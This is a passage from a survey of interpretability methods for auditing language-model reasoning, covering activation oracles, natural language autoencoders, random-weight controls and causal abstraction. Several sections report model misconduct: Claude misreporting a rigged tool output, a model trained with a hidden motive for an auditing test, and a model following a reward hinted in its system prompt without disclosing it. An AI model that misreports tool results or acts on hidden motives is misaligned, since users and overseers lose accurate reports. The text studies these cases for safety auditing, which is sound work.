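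The difficulty is greater for agents, which act over many steps while their input keeps changing. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that browses live websites. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't contain. It seems to have settled on searching, a sensible plan in general but not one the page's available actions allowed.

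To find which parts of the model were responsible for the invented actions, the researchers first strengthened some attention heads and weakened some of the small networks, in many combinations. The best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Altering one component at a time could make the model produce an invalid action. But the result was often a meaningless string of characters, unlike the plausible buttons and search boxes the unaltered model invented, so a component that can cause an error when disrupted isn't necessarily the one that normally causes it.

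The experiments also couldn't identify which part of the input was responsible for the agent's choice. Corrupting the list of actions often changed the choice, but in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history. Comparing a good run with a bad one didn't help much either. When the agent's chosen action was removed from the list, the agent invented one only 38% of the time, and after a single step the two runs were no longer comparable.

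A probe was more successful. It predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. For 1,000 actions at the original error rate, that would correct about 277 and spoil about 47. But the push was much less effective after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, and the researchers could not explain what the direction represented or why the error occurred.

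Aghzal and colleagues did not use transcoder graphs in these experiments, so the failures aren't direct evidence against them. Graphs would face some of the same obstacles, since each covers one prompt and one token, while an agent's mistake may depend on a plan it formed several pages earlier. An auditor can catch this particular error much more easily with a program that compares each action with the list and rejects any that isn't there.

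## Translating internal activations into readable text

A probe can only detect a property that someone chose in advance, and an attribution graph takes a trained person an hour or two to read. Several other methods have a language model put an activation into words. Anyone can read the result, and it may include something the auditor hadn't thought to look for. These methods matter more as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in its chain of thought.

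### From single words to sentences

The simplest of these methods is the logit lens, which Li and colleagues used to see when an answer became readable. It takes *W<sub>U</sub>*, the table of weights that a model uses to score tokens after its last layer, and applies it to the activation from an earlier layer *ℓ*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the formula is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell).$$

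Suppose a model is given the prompt "what is 15% of 80, plus 8?" and the lens gives "12" a high probability in a middle layer. The model may have worked out the intermediate result without writing it. But the lens produces only a list of likely tokens, so it doesn't show where the "12" came from or how the model will use it. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, Anthropic's newer Jacobian lens revealed a small set of concepts that a model can put into words and uses to reason over several steps.

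Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, describes an activation in sentences. The researcher writes a separate prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me about X", and replaces the model's activation at the placeholder with the one under study. The model then continues the prompt as if the placeholder were whatever the activation represents. This requires no training, but in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) consider it substantially less effective than training a model to describe activations.

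An activation oracle is a model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo, in which it has to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. An oracle given the model's activations revealed both the goal of the game and the secret word.

The question can mislead the oracle by suggesting what kind of answer to give. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a minimal training recipe, so other oracles may do better.

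### Training a describer and a rebuilder together

To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers about activations, but they rarely know what an activation contains. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, can be trained without such answers. An NLA has two parts. The describer, which Anthropic calls the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The rebuilder, or activation reconstructor, is another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It tries to reproduce the original activation from the description alone.

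Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is a description of it, and *R*(*z*) is what the rebuilder makes of that description. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

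where *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the rebuilder's error was 0.24, the FVE would be 0.7.

The describer can't interpret activations at first, so both parts begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text excerpts and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The describer learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the rebuilder learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the describer writes descriptions of new activations and gets a higher reward the more closely the rebuilder reconstructs the original activations from them. The rebuilder keeps training on the same descriptions. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ended with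 an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. Anthropic keeps the text readable by starting from Claude's guesses and penalizing the describer for moving too far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the rebuilder seems to rely mostly on what the words mean, though what they mean could still be false.

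### The tool result that Claude misreported

The best example of auditing a reasoning path comes from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem, whose answer was 491, with a code-running tool rigged to return 492. The model was told that the user couldn't see tool outputs, but also that it should report results accurately. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

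A grader would have given the answer full credit because 491 is correct, and a step verifier that redid the sum would have accepted it too. The only false statement is about what the tool returned, and nothing in the reply suggests that it is false. Checking the tool's log would reveal this, but not why Claude made the statement. Claude might have misread the output, decided to deceive the user, or relied on an answer it already had.

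Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes an initial analysis that found active features related to bugs and deception, which led the researchers to investigate whether Claude had meant to mislead. The NLA's descriptions suggested instead that Claude had calculated 491 in advance and went back to that answer when it wrote its reply. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the false report, not at the tokens leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

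An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 became active while Claude was reading the question, before it called the tool. Another feature, for numbers ending in 92, was active on the tool's output. Both features influenced the reply, the first more strongly. The researchers also had Claude continue the conversation as the user. The continuations included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which is consistent with the model representing its report as false after making it.

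The agreement between the descriptions and the graph is good evidence that Claude had already calculated 491. That evidence would be stronger if the researchers had suppressed the "ends in 91" feature and found that Claude then reported 492. The evidence about intent is weaker, because it depends on the descriptions not mentioning deception earlier, and descriptions can miss things. In another test, Claude wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the descriptions of the tokens right next to that remark didn't mention it.

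The case also doesn't show that the descriptions would have found the cause on their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the descriptions first and the graph as a check on them. In the system card, published three months earlier, the graph provides the innocent explanation, and the descriptions serve only as evidence about what happened after the answer. (The system card calls the describer an activation oracle, although it doesn't answer questions.)

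### How often the descriptions are false

The describer also hallucinates. For a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, its description correctly predicted a rhyme with "rabbit" but quoted a line, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text.

To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim its descriptions made about them. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Researchers who later tested the method independently report that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. These figures are approximate because Haiku sometimes misjudged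 claims.

This pattern makes NLAs harder to use for auditing a calculation, because intermediate results are details. An NLA is usually right about general claims such as "the model is doing arithmetic" but often wrong about specific ones such as "the model has reached 12". An auditor who took its descriptions literally could include hallucinated steps in their account of the reasoning path.

Open models have even higher error rates. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to compare every claim in the NLAs' descriptions with the source text. In a separate test, they gave the model only the description and had it pick the true continuation of the text from ten options.

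| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The descriptions were therefore very informative even though most of their claims had no support. One source text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the text gave someone's real name, but it offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could use it to recognize the passage but not to learn the name. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, since a model can represent words it expects to come next.

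More training doesn't seem to fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They then trained the rebuilder to model the range of activations that a description could fit, rather than a single best guess. This still left most claims unsupported, but it lowered their share from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen and from 77.8% to 60.8% for the smaller Gemma model.

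### Checks on a description

Anthropic's researchers recommend reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a claim that appears at several tokens. To test this, they described the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often the claims at the final token had appeared earlier. Repeated claims were more likely to be true, presumably because invented details tend to change from one description to the next. Checking for repetition wouldn't catch an error that the describer makes every time.

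An auditor can also compare the description with the input, which would show that nobody mentioned a white jacket. But this works only for claims about the input. The claim that Claude had already calculated 491 is about its internal computation, and the conversation contains nothing to compare it with. The measured error rates don't cover claims about internal computation either, so those claims could be more or less accurate than claims about the input.

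The rebuilder itself might seem a natural judge, since deleting a false claim shouldn't make reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims did do more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims to false alternatives instead of deleting them. If *r* is the quality of reconstruction, *z* is the description and *z<sub>c</sub>* is the same description with claim *c* changed, the claim matters to the rebuilder when

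$$r(z) - r(z_c) > \tau$$

for some small threshold *τ*. Of 1,517 specific claims by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% passed this test. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Still, reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend mainly on the gist.

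The most convincing check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. The researchers rebuild an activation from both versions, take the difference, and add it to the real activation:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of the line break in the carrot couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". With a strong enough push, Claude stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

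The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. But the behavior was fragile and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

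The experiment shows that the activation affected Claude's choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also interpret it as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests more cautiously that the change to the activation carries the content of the edit, and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. On that reading, the activation might hold a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

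### An NLA that started from false descriptions

Claude's guesses at the start of training could determine much of what an NLA later writes. In an independent test that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to each passage. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new passages. It counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage and gave partial credit for partly true claims.

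| Starting descriptions | FVE before joint training | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Joint training also made the first NLA less truthful. Its final truthfulness of 7.6% is close to the result for the released Qwen NLA, where Lek and colleagues found that about 7% of claims were supported.

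Two explanations seem likely, and both could be true. A few correct elements may carry most of the information. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which covers that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the rebuilder can learn. If a describer always wrote "cats" for passages about dogs, the rebuilder could learn that "cats" means dogs, so the descriptions would be useful even though they were all false.

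Dingeto found codes of this kind in small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the rebuilder came to depend on false wording. Between 53% and 89% of coded claims mattered to reconstruction with the original rebuilder, but only 8% to 23% did with a second one trained separately, while true claims kept their effect. Paraphrasing might not expose such a code, because a paraphrase of "the text is about cats" still mentions cats.

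More encouragingly, the independent test also showed that joint training can remove useless text. When the researchers added the same sentence, a remark that Carthage must be destroyed, to every starting description, training removed it in fewer than 100 rounds. The sentence took up limited space and, being identical everywhere, couldn't help the rebuilder tell activations apart. However, joint training creates no pressure to remove a falsehood that helps the rebuilder.

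The test used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic used for the same model. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 are far more accurate, so the 99.3% figure shouldn't be applied to it. But the researchers put its FVE at only 0.61, lower than that of either of their own NLAs. A high FVE shows that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, but an auditor can't use it as evidence that any particular claim in the description is true.

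### Using descriptions as evidence

A true description can also fail to explain anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a hypothetical example of a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the rebuilder to find the right activation, so replacing the second part with a false purpose might hardly change the score, even though the purpose is what an auditor wants to know.

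*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions help predict what a model's behavior depends on. The researchers collected unexpected behaviors from real conversations and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior.

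Opus 4.8 did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features, than it did with the conversation alone. This result held for two models under study and three families of predictors. In the random-number example, the NLA's output helped Opus 4.8 see that the names were misleading, but in other cases the tools missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

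Many of these behaviors were simple mistakes, and Karvonen and colleagues note that auditors often investigate more sophisticated behaviors. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence". In an audit of a reasoning path, a description can therefore suggest that a model used a hint or already had its answer, but the auditor still has to remove the hint or change a step to test this.

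Descriptions have done better at revealing what a model leaves out of its text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. AI auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the motive only 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

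The choice of layer affected this result. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned only some of the behaviors it caused. Each NLA reads only one layer, so a description that omits an intermediate result is poor evidence that the model never computed it. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

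Auditors most need a description to be right when they have no other way to check it. They can test a claim about a rhyme by editing the description, or a claim about a sum by making an attribution graph. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that researchers know the right answer about a hidden motive only in models where they planted the motive themselves.

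## How interpretability findings can mislead an auditor

When nobody knows the right answer, an auditor has to judge a finding by the method that produced it. Some faults are specific to one method, such as false descriptions of activations, but others affect nearly all methods. The most basic shared fault is that a method can produce a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

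In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar results. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has the architecture of a real model but has learned nothing. The paper lists several kinds of method that have produced plausible explanations of such networks:

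- Attribution maps, which highlight influential parts of the input, can still look sensible after researchers randomize the weights.
- Probes can recover information from random networks with high accuracy.
- Sparse autoencoders find features that seem to have clear meanings.
- Causal methods find circuits, and even whole algorithms.

An auditor can run the same control on a new finding. They first calculate a score for the real model, *T*<sub>obs</sub>, such as a probe's accuracy. They then randomize the weights *B* times, repeat the whole analysis on each random network, and count how often it scores at least as well:

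$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}[T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}]}{B+1}$$

If 3 out of 100 random networks match or beat the real model, *p̂* is 4/101, or about 0.04. A low value means that random networks rarely do as well as the real model.

The researchers tried this with probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own consistent vector, so a probe can learn during its own training that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

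A second test was more favorable to the model. Probes on Pythia-160M, a small open model, predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. A probe on the word vectors alone, before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers kept those vectors but randomized the layers, a probe at the last layer explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly but reliably better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography. But much of the information the probe found was already in the word vectors.

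The same control would be useful for a probe that detects false steps. If the probe works as well on a network with random weights, it is learning from the words of the step rather than from anything the trained model computes about them. A text classifier would then detect false steps without access to activations.

Testing many layers brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. If an auditor tests 32 layers at the usual threshold of 0.05, one or two will pass on average even if no layer contains anything real. Dividing the threshold by 32 corrects for this but requires at least 639 random networks, because *p̂* can't go below 1/(*B* + 1). It takes less compute to search all 32 layers of each random network too, and compare its best score with the audited model's best score.

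Other controls include randomizing only some layers, which can show which ones contribute, and shuffling the labels, which checks whether a probe would score well with no real pattern to learn. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but this wouldn't test an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting these errors a low bar.

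### Readable features from random networks

Researchers often judge sparse features by how easily a language model can describe them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, the AUROC of these judgments was about the same whether the network was trained or random. It fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

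A different measure did separate them. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that responds only to the token "Texas" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random networks it tended to stay low, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

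Heap and colleagues suggest these simple features may be real, because a random network can preserve structure already in the text. A feature with a good label can therefore reflect what is in the prompt without being evidence that the model computed it. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence, because the prompt mentioned Dallas but not Texas, and suppressing the features changed the answer.

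*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze some of the autoencoders' weights at random values instead of randomizing the model. When a probe could use five features at once, probing results came within 3% to 8% of those from fully trained autoencoders. Good probing results are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units the model uses.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

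A finding can pass a random-network control and still not be the only explanation that fits. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when the available evidence can't single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny circuit. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

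A common test of an explanation is to switch off everything outside it and check that the output stays the same. Keeping only *A*, only *B*, or both gives the right output every time, so all three explanations get a perfect score. Choosing the simplest still leaves two explanations, because *A* and *B* are interchangeable.

Forcing a unit to take a value it wouldn't normally have can separate them. The table shows what happens when the input is 0.

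| | Output if *A* is forced to 1 | Output if *B* is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real circuit | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation with *A* only | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation with *B* only | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with both | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose that *A* is a written step, *B* is the same result held internally, and either is enough to produce the answer. An auditor who deletes only the written step will see the same answer and might wrongly conclude that the model relied on its internal result. An auditor who removes only the internal result would also see the same answer, and would conclude that the model relied on the written step.

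Many different explanations can fit the same trained network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every circuit, and 85 reproduced its behavior perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

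As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem for an audit. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different units as a different explanation, and an auditor often won't care which units run it. It is also unclear how the results apply to language models, which are vastly larger but perform many more tasks. But the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

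### Causal abstraction and maps that are too powerful

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to test whether a model implements a particular algorithm. The researcher swaps an intermediate result between two runs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, the first run might answer "what is 15% of 80, plus 8?" and the second "what is 15% of 40, plus 1?", where the percentages are 12 and 6. If the model calculates the percentage first, replacing the 12 in the first run with the 6 should produce 6 + 8 = 14, which isn't the answer to either question. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

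To make the swap, the researcher has to know how the activation represents the percentage. They therefore train an alignment map, *φ*, an invertible function that turns the activation into a new list of numbers. Some of these, the set *S*, are supposed to hold the percentage. The researcher takes those from the second run and the rest from the first, then converts the list back into an activation:

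$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\left(\varphi(h_2)_S,\ \varphi(h_1)_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes meaningless if the map *φ* can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that the activations preserve all the information in the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it. A powerful enough map can use that information to find an activation that gives whatever output the algorithm predicts. The fit then comes from the map, although the researcher attributes it to the model.

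The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. The task was to work out who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate result, the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear maps, accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the model they followed through training, linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

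### Narrowing down the explanations

The obvious remedy, allowing only simple maps, assumes that models store information in simple ways, and there is growing evidence that they store some of it nonlinearly. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a model with an extra neuron that has no effect on its output. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction that does affect the output, giving a new direction at 45 degrees to each. Suppose the neuron's value differs by 4 between two runs and the value along the useful direction doesn't differ at all. Swapping the value along the combined direction changes the value along the useful direction by 2, so the output may change as if the neuron affected it.

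*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a model and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, that agreement may not show where the model represents each result. An auditor who wants to monitor or edit a result would need separate evidence of its location.

More interventions can rule out rival explanations, as in the circuit with two paths, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will do this. An auditor only has to distinguish between explanations that imply different answers to the audit's question, such as whether the model used a written step, rather than choose among all 45,543 interpretations of a network. If the remaining explanations all imply the same answer, the auditor can report it without determining which explanation is correct.

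Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation only needs to predict and control behavior. This view is reasonable for repairing a model but less helpful for auditing a reasoning path, because two explanations can predict the same answer and differ on how the model reached it.

When several explanations remain, the auditor should report all of them and say how stable they are. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers seldom give any measure of uncertainty for the circuits they find. A simple one is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

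$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits from four samples of 1,000 examples each, using the Jaccard index: the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct connections across both. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 60 of them shared, have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. The paper also presents a method whose circuits vary less from sample to sample. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the analyst's settings instead of the sample, and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear in the resulting circuits. Its experiments cover only short factual prompts and models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

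However, a method can give stable results and still miss a path. In the circuit with two paths, a method that always reported *A* and never *B* would have a perfect Jaccard index.

### When the explanation describes a substitute

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, with error nodes that correct the substitute's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that these corrections are specific to one input. If an auditor changes a number in the question from 80 to 90, the old corrections no longer apply, and the auditor cannot be sure the graph holds for the new answer.

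*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two measures of how good the substitute is without corrections. Reconstruction is how closely each transcoder's output matches that of the part it replaces, and replacement is how closely the whole substitute's predictions match the model's. Small errors in each layer can add up, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good replacement. The paper argues that an explanation needs good replacement, because changes to the substitute should have the same effects as changes to the original.

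The choice of measure also matters for replacement. Suppose the original gives "12" a probability of 0.90 and "14" a probability of 0.10, while the substitute gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Both rank "12" as the most likely token, but the substitute is close to choosing "14". The Kullback–Leibler divergence reflects this difference, since it is 0.29 here and would be 0 if the predictions were identical.

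Substitute models vary widely in quality. Ameisen and colleagues found that theirs agreed with the original model on the most likely token only about 50% of the time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a different and possibly easier set of prompts. Even that rate is too low for long reasoning. If errors were independent, a substitute writing 100 tokens by itself would match the original on all of them only about 27% of the time.

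An auditor can use a graph alone to show that a route through the corrected substitute model helps produce a particular token on a particular prompt. They also need to intervene on the original model before claiming that it took this route. They should report how much of the output comes from error nodes, because these may hide an intermediate result that the graph doesn't show.

### Examples chosen because they worked

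Researchers tend to publish the explanations that make sense. The well-known graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku come from the roughly one in four prompts for which the method gave satisfying insight. Those prompts are probably not typical, since a prompt with a simple mechanism is more likely to produce a readable graph. An auditor who sees these graphs could easily overestimate the chance of getting a readable one from their own prompt.

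To avoid this, an auditor can pick cases at random before seeing any results and report how many they tried, including the unreadable ones. The number of cases matters even when every test succeeds. If an explanation passes an intervention test on all 30 randomly chosen steps, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. After only two successful repairs, like those in the CRV study, it could be as high as 78%.

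### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A finding can also mislead readers, who may trust an explanation because it is well written. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They recruited high school graduates who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers.

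| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, but they accepted wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning makes people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, which makes such arguments a promising remedy. But each percentage in the middle columns comes from only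 about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

A more worrying result for an audit is that participants found explanations unrelated to R1's process the most helpful for understanding it. They said that 83.0% of the arguments for an answer helped them understand how R1 had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the full reasoning. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after R1 had answered.

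In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But if most of the explanations were right, the volunteers could have improved just by following them. A study has to include wrong explanations to show whether readers can catch them.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one explanation in which a model justified a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted fault.

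| Planted fault | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or inference | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Hallucinated detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers who missed a fault gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as the rating from those who had read a sound explanation. Those who noticed a fault gave it 1.99. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording) but hardly affected their trust. The workers had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, so people who aren't looking for one might catch fewer.

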